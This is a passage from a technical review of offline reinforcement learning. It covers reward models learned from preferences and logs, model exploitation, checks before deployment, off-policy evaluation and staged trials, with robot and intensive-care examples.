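For robots, a vision-language model can replace the person who ranks or scores the log. The model takes a video and a task description and outputs a judgement, such as whether the task succeeded or how far it has progressed. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 such methods and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots.

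The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to separate good ones from bad ones. Their scores for individual steps were less reliable because they tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Many models learn from successful demonstrations, where later steps are almost always closer to completion, so they get little training in detecting setbacks, such as a robot dropping something it has already placed. One evaluator, RoboReward, was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. None of the 27 evaluators indicated when the camera had missed the view needed to judge the attempt.

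Training a policy on such a reward makes these errors more serious. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which such training raised the success rate but also made the robot handle the wrong object more often. For an offline project, a sensible compromise is to have the model rank whole trajectories and then fit a reward to the rankings, as TROFI does. People should check some of the rankings, particularly for attempts that nearly succeeded.

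### Errors that remain

Avoiding rollouts removes one important source of error, because the policy cannot drift into impossible states generated by a model and the reward is not adjusted to fit them. Other errors remain, even though there is no model to inspect for them.

With discrete states, averaging over logged next states gives the same answer as a model built from transition counts, so a log with too few or too many falls still distorts the reward. For example, if the log has one fall in 27 crossings, a method given the values of the goal and the pit assigns crossing a reward of −1.9 instead of zero.

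Actions missing from the log also affect the reward, because V(s′) depends on every action available in the next state. Suppose the log contains only two of the 25 possible doses for some state, and both have a Q-value of zero. If the network assigns very low values to the other 23, V is log 2, or 0.7. If it assigns them zero as well, V is log 25, or 3.2. The second case lowers the previous step's reward by about 2.5, although the log is the same. Conservative methods push down the values of actions missing from the log, a form of pessimism that affects the learned reward as the uncertainty penalty did.

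Labelling depends on coverage too. As with other rewards learned from preferences, TROFI's scores are guesses for states unlike those in the ranked trajectories.

The two approaches differ more in how well their rewards transfer. A reward calculated from values can contain the old dynamics, as IQ-Learn's did after the repair to the crossing. A reward fitted to ranked trajectories can avoid this if some of them end in the pit, because the ranking compares outcomes directly. Such a reward would favour the goal over the detour and the detour over the pit, so an agent would use the repaired crossing. The size of the pit's penalty would remain uncertain, though, because a penalty of either 20 or 50 would make a trip that ends in the pit so much worse than the detour that people would always rank it lower.

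### When to leave out the model

A model-free method is the better choice when next states are hard to predict and the policy will face the same dynamics as the expert. Camera images and medical records with many irrelevant variables are hard to predict, and a model would use most of its capacity on details that do not affect the reward. GLADIUS suits this case if the set of actions is finite and one action has a known reward. IQ-Learn is simpler to run, but the HalfCheetah results suggest using it only when nearly all the data come from an expert.

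Labelling suits a log of mixed quality when someone can tell the better trajectories from the worse ones. In Tan and colleagues' sepsis project, for example, a language model graded the discharge summaries. Behaviour cloning may be enough if the aim is only to reproduce the expert's behaviour under unchanged conditions. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* reports that behaviour cloning scored at least as well as GLADIUS with seven or more demonstrations, although GLADIUS did better on Lunar Lander with one or three.

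An explicit environment model is worth learning when the log contains many non-expert transitions, which Offline ML-IRL can use and IQ-Learn cannot. It is also necessary when the dynamics will change. A team that changes only the reward, for instance by adding a penalty for using a drug, can relabel the log and train again. A team whose hospital replaces its equipment has to estimate the new dynamics, and should start from a reward that depends on patients' outcomes rather than on the doses that used to produce them.

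## Asking people for preferences when no policy can be run

One way to learn a reward that depends on outcomes is to ask people which outcomes they prefer. Comparing two trajectories is easier than demonstrating good behaviour, but every comparison takes an expert's time, so the choice of comparisons matters. If nobody can run a policy in the deployment environment, the trajectories can come from the log or from rollouts in a model learned from the log.

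### Comparing logged trajectories

Shin and colleagues trained the maze-circling robot with Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), which asks people which of two segments from the log they prefer. OPRL trains an ensemble of reward networks on the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry model. It then draws random pairs of segments and asks about the pair on which the networks disagree most. If a fraction p of the networks predicts that a person will prefer one segment, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the networks split evenly and zero when they all agree. Shin and colleagues also tried a measure of information gain, which avoids pairs where every network predicts a nearly even chance of either answer, but disagreement within an ensemble worked best.

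People who answer these questions see only things that really happened, but the log limits what they can compare. For example, if every logged trip starts on the same toll road, the toll affects both trips in a comparison equally, so no comparison shows whether people mind paying it. Pace and colleagues built a similar five-state problem in which every logged trajectory passes through a low-reward state. Finding a good policy took about 30 comparisons of logged trajectories, but only four of simulated ones.

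### Comparing simulated trajectories

Pace and colleagues' own method, Sim-OPRL, asks about trajectories from a learned environment model. It works as follows:

1. Train five environment models on different random samples of the log. The more they disagree about what follows a state and action, the larger the penalty for that state and action.
2. Train five reward networks on different samples of the answers so far.
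3. For each reward network, train a policy in the learned environment to maximise that network's reward minus the penalty.
4. Roll out each policy ten times in the learned environment, and pick the two trajectories whose order the reward networks disagree about most.
5. Ask the expert which is better, add the answer to the data, and return to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, train a final policy on the average reward, minus penalties for disagreement among the reward networks and among the environment models.

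Sim-OPRL is optimistic about rewards when it chooses questions for the expert. If even one reward network assigns a high reward to a treatment, a policy will try it in simulation, and the expert may be asked about it. This is safe because no patient receives the treatment and the expert's answer can correct the network. But the answer can't correct the environment model, because it only says which outcome is better. If the log has no record of what a high dose does, a clinician's opinion of the simulated result gives no information about the real one. Sim-OPRL is therefore pessimistic about transition dynamics throughout. The final policy is also pessimistic about rewards, since no further answers will correct the reward estimates.

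In Offline ML-IRL, a similar penalty distorted the learned reward. Here the penalty affects which trajectories the expert sees, but the method fits the reward only to the expert's answers. Errors in the environment model need not distort the reward either. In the crossing example, the detour is worth 8, the goal 10 and the pit −20. An expert comparing a simulated trip to the goal with one along the detour will usually prefer the goal, however often crossings succeed in the model.

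### How model error limits the value of questions

The model's errors still affect the policy. Suppose the comparisons reveal all three rewards exactly, but the model assumes that the crossing succeeds 95% of the time instead of 90%. The crossing's estimated value is then 8.5, compared with 8 for the detour, so a policy that picks the route with the higher estimate always crosses. The crossing's true value is 7, so the policy loses one point per trip compared with the detour, and asking more questions about rewards would not reduce the loss.

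The two-part bound from Pace and colleagues mentioned earlier has the same structure. With high probability, the return of Sim-OPRL's final policy falls short of the best possible by at most

H · R_max · C_T · √(c_T L_T / N_o) + 2κ · √(c_R L_R / N_p)

The left part is the transition term and the right part is the reward term. N_o is the number of logged transitions, and N_p is the number of answers. The transition term also depends on the number of steps H, the largest return R_max, and C_T, which is large when the log poorly covers what the best policy would do. The c's are constants, and the L's grow slowly with the complexity of the models and the confidence required.

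The bound for OPRL multiplies the reward term by another coverage factor, C_R, which can be very large if the logged pairs provide little information about the best policy's trajectories. Sim-OPRL avoids this factor by generating trajectories from policies that might be the best.

The factor κ reflects how little information a lopsided comparison gives. If one patient recovers and another dies, nearly everyone prefers the first outcome, so their answers show which is better but not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, κ is about 5 when returns differ by at most 1, and about 150 when they can differ by as much as 5.

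The *model gap* is how much return a policy loses if it is trained in the learned environment with the true reward. The number of questions needed to reach a given target is roughly proportional to

1 / (target gap − model gap)²

For a target of 20 points below the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, this gives:

| Model gap | Room left for reward error | Questions needed, relative to a perfect model |
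|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 16 |
| 19 | 1 | 400 |

Raising the model gap from 5 to 15 multiplies the number of questions needed by nine. At a gap of 20, the formula gives no sufficient number. Collecting more data may then help more than asking more questions. If the model gap shrinks as fast as the transition term does, quadrupling the logged data would cut a gap of 15 to 7.5, and the project would need about a sixth as many questions.

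Errors in the reward and the model can cancel out, so the model gap is not a strict minimum. Pace and colleagues give an example with two actions, worth 0.8 and 0.4, where the log makes the better one look riskier. An agent that knows the true reward picks the worse action, while an agent that knows nothing about the reward rates the two equally and may pick the better one by luck. A project cannot rely on that luck.

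### Tests on simulated patients and robots

Pace and colleagues counted how many questions each approach needed to get within 20 points of the best policy. The last column is for a method that can run policies in the environment and improve its model as it goes.

| Task | Random logged pairs | Most uncertain logged pairs | Simulated pairs | With access to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
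| Small grid | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | Not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The patients in the sepsis test were simulated. Each was in one of 1,440 possible states and could receive any combination of antibiotics, a blood-pressure drug and ventilation. The log held 10,000 episodes from a policy that was close to optimal apart from some random actions, so it was probably more favourable than real hospital records. The answers came from the simulator's reward (+1 for survival and −1 for death), not from clinicians. A project with real records and human answers would probably need more than 225 questions.

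The comparison also gives simulated pairs a wider search, which may explain some of their advantage. Five policies with ten rollouts each give 1,000 pairs from different policies, while the method using uncertain logged pairs searched only 45 pairs for each question.

The quality of the log mattered more than the source of the pairs. With 30 questions on HalfCheetah, simulated pairs led to a score of 49 when the log came from random behaviour and 80 when it included expert behaviour. The most uncertain logged pairs led to scores of 47 and 72 with the same two logs. On the five-state problem, a larger log also reduced the number of questions needed for both kinds of pairs. But when every trajectory in the log followed the same optimal path, there was little to compare, and both the reward and the dynamics were hard to learn.

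Pace and colleagues also removed parts of Sim-OPRL on the five-state problem. Performance fell when they removed pessimism about dynamics from either the simulated trajectories or the final policy. It also fell when they compared any two plausible policies instead of the pair for which the reward networks' predictions differed most.

### Whether people can judge simulated trajectories

Sim-OPRL relies on people giving sensible answers about events that never happened and may be impossible. *RENEW* (2026) points out that if the environment model lets an agent pass through a wall, a person may prefer that trajectory because it reaches the goal sooner. That preference encourages model exploitation, because it makes a policy trained in the same model more likely to head for the wall. The uncertainty penalty helps only if the environment models disagree about what happens at the wall. A person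 asked whether the trajectory was physically plausible would reject it, and *RENEW* uses such judgements to repair the model.

The best evidence that people can give useful feedback on simulated behaviour comes from ReQueST, a method that asks users to rate trajectories generated with a learned model. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced the method. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it with paid contractors in a video-game-like arena, where an agent collects apples and can fall off the edge.

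Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours to supply data for a model that predicts video frames. Rating 700 simulated clips then took only ten hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good each moment was. The first 500 clips showed random actions. For the other 200, the method searched for actions that the current reward model rated very high or very low, which exposes mistakes in the reward model that an agent could exploit.

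An agent that planned with the learned model and reward collected two of the three apples on average. The whole process, including the contractors' exploration, involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning agent. The ratings were therefore accurate enough to be useful, but the agent also needed a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, because otherwise the best strategy would have been to stand next to one.

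The contractors had a fairly easy job. Each clip was 50 frames long, less than a second of play, so the model's errors had little time to build up. Their instructions were to rate how close the agent was to the nearest visible apple and to give negative scores near the edge, which does not require spotting impossible events. A clinician reading 18 steps of simulated lactate and blood pressure would have a much harder task, and none of these studies tested it. Until someone tests this, short simulated segments that start from logged states seem safer than whole simulated hospital stays. Simulated patients do have one advantage, which Pace and colleagues point out: experts can judge them without seeing anyone's real records.

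### Choosing better questions from the log

A project that does not trust its model enough to show people its rollouts can still improve its choice of logged pairs. OPRL tries to reduce uncertainty about the reward everywhere, including for behaviour so poor that no good policy would repeat it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, look for uncertainty about long-term value instead. They train a value function V for each reward network and ask about the two logged segments with the largest value of

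|(V_i(τ₁) − V_j(τ₁)) − (V_i(τ₂) − V_j(τ₂))|

For example, suppose one value function gives two segments scores of 10 and 4, and another gives them 5 and 8. The first function favours the first segment by 6 points and the second function favours the second segment by 3, so the result is 6 + 3 = 9.

OPRIDE also adds a form of pessimism. When it trains the policy, it cuts the discount factor to about 0.7 for the 30% of logged steps where the value estimates vary most, so rewards after those steps count for less. This is cautious when future rewards are positive, as the paper assumes. But if the rewards include a penalty for death, discounting that penalty more heavily could make an uncertain treatment look safer than it is.

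With ten questions per task, OPRIDE averaged 61 across 24 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, compared with 33 for OPRL and 53 for IDRL, an earlier method that also looks for questions about the best policy. On a set of maze tasks, OPRIDE averaged 57, OPRL 27 and IDRL 53.

Such scores can be misleading, because Shin and colleagues found that on many standard datasets, replacing every reward with zero produces policies as good as those trained on the true reward. Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore tested a reward of zero on seven of the Meta-World tasks:

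| Task | Zero reward | OPRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

OPRIDE beat the zero reward on all seven tasks, though only narrowly on Push. OPRL did worse than the zero reward on six of them, so a reward learned from a few poorly chosen questions can be worse than no reward.

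Much of OPRIDE's advantage comes from how it chooses questions. On another set of seven tasks, with the discount rule used in every case, the average was 58 with random questions, 57 with OPRL's disagreement rule and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. In Pace and colleagues' results, by contrast, disagreement usually beat random choice. The small number of questions may explain the difference, since reward networks trained on fewer than ten answers can disagree for arbitrary reasons.

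The evidence for the discount rule is weaker. The paper reports that the rule works much better than penalising the reward. However, the scores for the reward penalty are identical to those of a version that also chose its questions at random, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

Another way to ask fewer questions is to learn more from each answer. A preference between two segments does not show which steps mattered. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that rewards learned from preferences are often nearly the same at every step of a segment. They use a single expert demonstration to give more weight to steps that closely resemble something the expert did. On eight Meta-World tasks, the method's average success rate was 62% with 100 comparisons and 69% with 200, compared with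 46% and 50% for OPRL. Adding one demonstration to 100 comparisons therefore helped more than adding another 100 comparisons. However, a mistake that decides the outcome, such as dropping an object, may look unlike anything the expert did and so get little weight.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) transfers preferences from related tasks instead of asking people new questions, but it has to run policies on the new task.

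### Learning from the log before asking

Most of these methods use the answers to learn a reward and then train a policy on the log. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, begin with the log. Before using any preferences, their method, FB-PbRL, learns to predict a policy's occupancy measure from any starting state and action. It approximates this as a product of two lists of numbers:

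expected visits to (s′, a′) from (s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)

Here z is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represents a task, and the method learns a policy for every z. If the reward were known, the right z would be the average of B(s, a) r(s, a) over the log, and the value of an action would be F(s, a, z) · z.

Only z then has to be learned from the preferences, which is a much smaller problem than training a reward network from scratch. FB-PbRL averages B over each segment and searches for the z that best matches the preferred segments and least matches the rejected ones. It then adjusts F, B and z together, because representations learned without a specific task may not separate good behaviour from bad very clearly.

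Yang, Hsu and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated control tasks, using logs from agents that had explored without any task. They generated the preference comparisons from the true reward. With 2,000 comparisons, FB-PbRL averaged 763 out of 1,000 on a two-legged walker and 847 on a four-legged robot, while OPRL averaged 254 and 631. With 200 comparisons, FB-PbRL's score on the four-legged robot was only about 10% lower.

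F and B still depend on what the log covers, as an ordinary environment model does. In a maze with four possible goals, FB-PbRL scored between 598 and 927 on three of them. On the fourth, in a corner with little logged data, it scored only 6, even with 2,000 comparisons. The other methods also did badly there, with a best score of 78.

Another experiment used comparisons made by people on three robot-hand and robot-arm datasets. FB-PbRL scored 70, 89 and 71, while the best alternative on each scored 76, 75 and 70. However, on the two robot-hand datasets, 60% and 55% of the human comparisons contradicted the true reward. They were no better a guide to that reward than random answers, which would contradict it about half the time.

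The paper treats the disagreement as noise, but noise alone does not explain the policies' scores of 70 and 89. People may have been judging something useful that the programmed reward leaves out, or most of the performance may have come from the data, as it did with the zero rewards. Training FB-PbRL on the same comparisons with the answers shuffled would help distinguish these explanations.

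## Checking the model and the reward before deployment

A test such as shuffling people's answers only works if someone can score the resulting policies. Researchers usually score them in the simulator that generated the data. A hospital with only logged data has no such simulator, so it often has to evaluate a policy in the same environment model used to train it.

In supervised learning, developers test a model on held-out data. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that offline reinforcement learning has no equivalent for policies, because nobody can run them under the true dynamics. Held-out records come from the old policy, so they don't show what would happen under a new one.

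In the crossing example, the policy gave up a detour worth 8 because the model's success rate was 95% instead of the true 90%. Evaluating that policy in the same model would give a score of 8.5, although its real score is 7. Simulating more trips would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Choosing settings inside a learned model, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues did, carries the same risk, since a model error can favour a bad setting.

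### Model exploitation

Model exploitation, in which a policy scores well by using the model's errors, can happen without intent. Training makes many small changes to a policy and keeps those that raise the predicted return, whether the policy has actually improved or the model overestimates its return.

This selection turns seemingly harmless errors into a bias. Suppose 25 doses are equally good, and the model's estimates of their values have independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The dose with the highest estimate will look about 2 points better than it is. Over many steps, the policy can repeatedly choose the same overrated action.

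*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. Suppose the model's success rate for the crossing is 91%, which makes the crossing worth 7.3 instead of 7. The detour, worth 8, still ranks first. Suppose also that the trip includes a later, unrelated choice, where the better option is worth 0.8 more than the worse one. Crossing and then choosing the better option scores 8.1 in the model and 7.8 in reality. Taking the detour and then choosing the worse option scores 8 in both, so the model ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

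This error does no harm, because training would find the policy that takes the detour and then the better option, which is best in both. The definition covers any wrong ranking, including one between two policies that nobody would deploy.

### Why some wrong rankings are unavoidable

The paper proves that an imperfect model almost always ranks some policies wrongly. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, a fixed reward, and a set of policies that includes at least one policy and every policy obtained by slightly changing its action probabilities. Unless all policies are worth the same, the model's ranking then either matches the true ranking across the whole set or reverses the order of some pair. This still holds if the set contains only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

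The proof compares how the model's return and the real return change as the policy changes. At any policy, each return has a direction of change that raises it fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. If they coincide throughout even a small region, the two returns must rank all policies the same way, because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere.

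The theorem does not show that training will find a harmful error. It also does not cover continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, or a team's choice among a finite list of finished policies, such as eight candidates. The paper gives an example of three policies that are ranked correctly under every possible model, but it gives no general rule for when a finite list is safe.

A second result limits how serious the contradictions can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Let δ be half the ℓ₁ distance between the model and reality at the state and action where they differ most. The model and reality can then prefer opposite policies by at most

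h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Largest contradiction, δ = 0.01 | Largest contradiction, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 9.0 |

An example in the paper reaches this limit. One action keeps the agent in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while another may move it permanently to a state with no reward. The model swaps the effects of the two actions.

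Solving the formula for h gives the safe horizon, the longest one at which contradictions stay within a chosen tolerance. With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, it is 11 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep h below √(tolerance/δ), which gives 10 steps. Even within the safe horizon, the policy that scores highest in the model could fall short of the best policy by up to twice the tolerance, because the model may overestimate the first and underestimate the second.

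A team cannot measure δ from a log, for the same reason it cannot measure the maximum error in Viano and colleagues' bound. The checks below therefore focus on the states and actions that the new policy would use. They test the model first, then the reward, then the policy.

### Multi-step prediction on held-out data

The model should be tested on whole held-out trajectories, because steps from the same patient resemble each other and training on some of them makes the rest easier to predict. The actions from these trajectories should then be replayed in the model, as in the earlier test for simulators, but for as many steps as the rollouts used in training, since prediction errors can compound over a rollout. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent problems.

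A model's average error can hide mistakes in the predictions that matter most, so evaluators should also check its probabilities. If the model gives a 10% chance of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, that fall should occur in about 10% of such cases. Evaluators should also measure the error in the predicted rewards, as Han and colleagues did for their robot.

This check can reveal errors about behaviour in the log, but not about actions missing from it. Evaluators can group the results by how often each action appears in the log, and compare these counts with how often the new policy takes that action.

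### Agreement between independent models

A developer can split the log by patient or by trip, fit a separate model to each half, train the policy in one model, and test it in the other. Suppose one half of the log contains 50 crossings with two falls, and the other contains 50 with seven. The crossing is worth 8.8 in the first model, so a policy trained there will cross, but the crossing is worth only 5.8 in the second. The drop shows that the policy was relying on chance features of its own data.

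This test is stronger when the models are of different types, because two copies of the same network may fill a gap in the data in the same way. As with an ensemble, though, agreement between the models is weak evidence about dangers missing from the data. The test also cannot detect a fault in the records, such as a sensor that always reads too high.

### RENEW: repairing the model with human judgements

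When these checks find a weak spot, the obvious remedy is to collect more data there. If that is too dangerous or expensive, *RENEW* proposes asking people which of two simulated transitions is more realistic. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces the total reward with the log-probability the model gives each transition. If the model gives one next state a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, it predicts that a person will choose the first 75% of the time. If the person chooses the second, training raises its probability relative to the first.

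The method repeats these steps:

1. Measure how much three models disagree about what follows each state and action.
2. Choose starting states at random, favouring those with more disagreement, and choose actions at random.
3. Generate several possible next states for each, and ask which is the most realistic.
4. Adjust the models to fit the answers.

The main test used maze models, each trained on 500 transitions. With 1,600 answers, RENEW corrected more errors than a version that chose starting states without using disagreement.

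| Maze | Correct transitions before repair | After repair, states chosen evenly | After repair, RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 answers about states chosen evenly raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. RENEW's results were weaker on two control tasks with continuous states. Choosing states evenly worked better than RENEW on both tasks when each question offered two candidates.

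An answer also provides much less information than a recorded transition. Without targeted questions, models trained from scratch needed about a million answers to learn as much as they could from 1,000 recorded transitions. A program with access to the true next state supplied every answer, so these experiments do not show how well people would do. They also measured the models' accuracy, not the return of policies trained in them. In the 10 × 10 maze, the model still got 2.8% of transitions wrong after repair, and a policy may be able to exploit even one wall that the model lets it pass through.

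The approach works better for impossible events than for misjudged risks. A person can see that an agent has gone through a wall, but can't tell whether a crossing should fail 5% or 10% of the time. If someone always chose the likelier of two outcomes, the model would learn that the rarer one never happens, which could make a risky treatment look safe.

### Reward scores on trajectories of known quality

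The usual tests of a learned reward need the true reward and an environment to run the policy in, which an offline project lacks. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), for example, reports the learned reward's correlation with the environment's own reward and the return of a policy trained on the learned reward. Without a true reward, a team can ask people to rank a held-out sample of trajectories and check whether the learned reward gives the same ranking. The sample should include near misses as well as failures, since disasters are easy to tell from successes. It also has to be fairly large, because agreement on 80 of 100 pairs is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 71% to 87%.

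A learned reward can pass this test even if it follows the wrong rule. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network trained to reproduce the true reward on an expert's transitions in a small grid world. The network matched the true reward closely on those transitions but had learned a different rule. In a modified version of the grid, an agent following the learned reward would have gone to an object that destroys the goal and received a return of zero.

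Training several rewards from different random starting points can expose such ambiguity. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), the methods differed in how many of five training runs learned a spurious goal. A team can compare its rewards on both logged and simulated trajectories, or measure the STARC distance between them in the model. If the rewards disagree, the data are not enough to determine what people want, but even rewards that agree may share a mistake.

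### Retraining on a different dataset

A stricter test freezes the reward and trains a new policy from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) did this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from simulated preferences. On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of preference questions. Longer training improved the original agent, but new agents trained on the finished reward performed worse. This is probably because a skilled agent produces mostly good trajectories to compare, so the reward is trained on few examples of the poor behaviour that every new agent starts with.

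Another experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The network had given high rewards to places that the original agent rarely visited. Averaging five networks removed these failures without noticeably changing the original agent's performance.

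An offline team can use the frozen reward to label a log from another hospital or year, as Zeng and colleagues did with a second robot dataset, and then train a new policy on that log. This can reveal a reward that works only alongside its original policy or model. Without access to the deployment environment, the team has to judge the new policy by its choices, for example by showing clinicians the cases where it departs from normal practice. Reasonable choices do not prove that the reward is good, because offline algorithms can produce them with almost any reward.

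### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Some agents were trained on the true reward, and others on a wrong reward, which was zero, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. On Hopper, policies trained on the wrong rewards often beat behaviour cloning, and some beat policies trained on the true reward.

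The cause is pessimism combined with how people collect data. In one example, an agent in a grid should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stop when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm treats whatever follows the end of a short recording as bad. It therefore selects the behaviour that keeps the agent within the data longest, which leads to the key whatever the reward.

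Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will do nearly as well as possible with a wrong reward if every way of staying within the data is nearly optimal. This condition held roughly for Hopper, where recordings end when the robot falls, and for expert data, where staying close to the data means copying the expert. The condition failed for logs from many different policies, which include both good and bad ways to stay within the data. On HalfCheetah, where every recording lasts 1,000 steps, wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

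This may help explain why a reward of zero did so well in Shin and colleagues' tests, and some later work controls for the effect. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains policies on the same three wrong rewards and treats a dataset as unsuitable for testing if those policies do well. Li and colleagues suggest scoring a dataset by dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the lowest return from a wrong reward. If the best possible return is 100 and the lowest from a wrong reward is 60, the score is 2.5. If the lowest is 95, the score is 20, and the dataset is of little use for testing any reward.

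A hospital cannot measure those returns, but it can train one policy on the learned reward and another on a reward of zero, then compare their choices in held-out states. If they choose the same dose 95% of the time, the learned reward has little effect on the dose, which depends mostly on the data.

The bias in the data can also favor the wrong behavior. Patients who recover quickly leave intensive care, so the longest records may belong to the sickest patients. An algorithm that treats the end of every record as unknown could learn to prolong treatment. Recording discharge as a good outcome would help prevent this.

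### Hidden tuning in published results

Published scores often depend on tests that an offline project cannot run. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four procedures: (1) training one policy and deploying it unchanged, (2) choosing among several policies by trials before deployment, (3) choosing among them after deployment, and (4) continuing to train after deployment. Many researchers say their methods need no interaction, but in effect they choose policies through an unlimited number of trials before deployment. Several model-based methods also use the true rule for when an episode ends, which a real user would have to learn or guess.

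To measure how much tuning the algorithms need, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies with randomly chosen settings for each of ten algorithms on nine datasets. They simulated a team choosing among eight of these policies with a fixed number of one-episode trials. No algorithm was consistently best. Outside the locomotion tasks, the three model-based methods, including the MOPO method that Zeng and colleagues use to train their policies, never ranked above sixth and failed to beat behaviour cloning. Part of the problem was how these methods trained the policy. Replacing the policy-training component in MOPO gave better results than the older model-based methods on six of the nine datasets.

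More trials sometimes led to a worse choice, because some policies had a lower average but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always scores 80, and seven others each score 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. After one trial of each policy, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the seven has scored 100, so the team will almost certainly pick a policy with a lower average.

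A team that can't run any trials should use the earlier checks to finalize its settings before looking at predicted returns. If it can run a few, it should use them to test a short list of different policies, several times each.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that another policy produced. In its most direct form, importance sampling, it gives more weight to logged trajectories that the new policy would be likely to produce:

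estimated return = average over trajectories of [Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_log(aₜ | sₜ)] × return

Here π is the new policy and π_log is the one that produced the log. This method avoids the circular problem because it doesn't use the environment model, but long trajectories leave it with very little data. Suppose the new policy always picks one dose per state, and clinicians pick the same dose 50% of the time. They would match the policy on all 18 steps in one stay out of 262,144. Tan and colleagues' 25,370 stays would probably not include any such stay, even if every stay lasted the full 18 steps. With 80% agreement at each step there would be about 460, and with 90% about 3,800. The method therefore works best for small changes to current practice.

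Another approach learns the new policy's values from logged transitions. Its estimates are steadier, but they can be badly wrong for actions that are rare in the log. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches and remain accurate if either the learned values or the estimated action probabilities are right. None of these methods can correct for unrecorded reasons behind clinicians' choices.

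*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* concluded in 2022 that such estimates were not yet reliable enough for tuning. They are more useful for rejecting a policy that looks clearly worse than current practice. The estimates should also cover outcomes outside the learned reward, such as survival, because a policy can score highly on a learned reward that is wrong.

### A staged trial with a fallback

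Resolving the remaining uncertainty requires real use, starting where mistakes would do the least harm. The policy can first make recommendations that nobody follows. This reveals faulty data feeds and absurd recommendations, and shows how often the policy disagrees with current practice, but it doesn't show what would happen if the recommendations were followed. Next, a person can approve each action, with the policy limited to doses or movements that are common in the log. The policy should act alone only after these stages, and at first in a few cases.

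Before the trial starts, the team should decide what will end it and what will take over. The fallback needs testing too, because the new policy may leave a patient or robot in a state that the old policy never handled. Gazi and colleagues describe deployment as a cycle in which people analyse the data from each round before revising the system for the next. Each round also supplies records that the original log lacked.

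### A worked example

In this invented case, a warehouse robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the highest possible return is 10. Each move either succeeds or jams the robot and ends the trip. The current policy has an average return of 6.0 over thousands of logged trips. A new policy has a return of 7.5 in the learned model. The team will try it only if it is expected to gain at least 0.5 over the current policy after allowing for errors in the model.

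On held-out trips, the predicted jam rates for common moves are within one percentage point of the real rates, after allowing for chance. But the new policy also makes fast turns, and the log contains only 60 of them, none with a jam. As a rule of thumb, no failures in n attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, which here is 5%. The model assumes that fast turns never jam. It can therefore overestimate the policy's return by at most

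0.9 × 10 × Σ (discounted number of moves × possible error in the jam rate)

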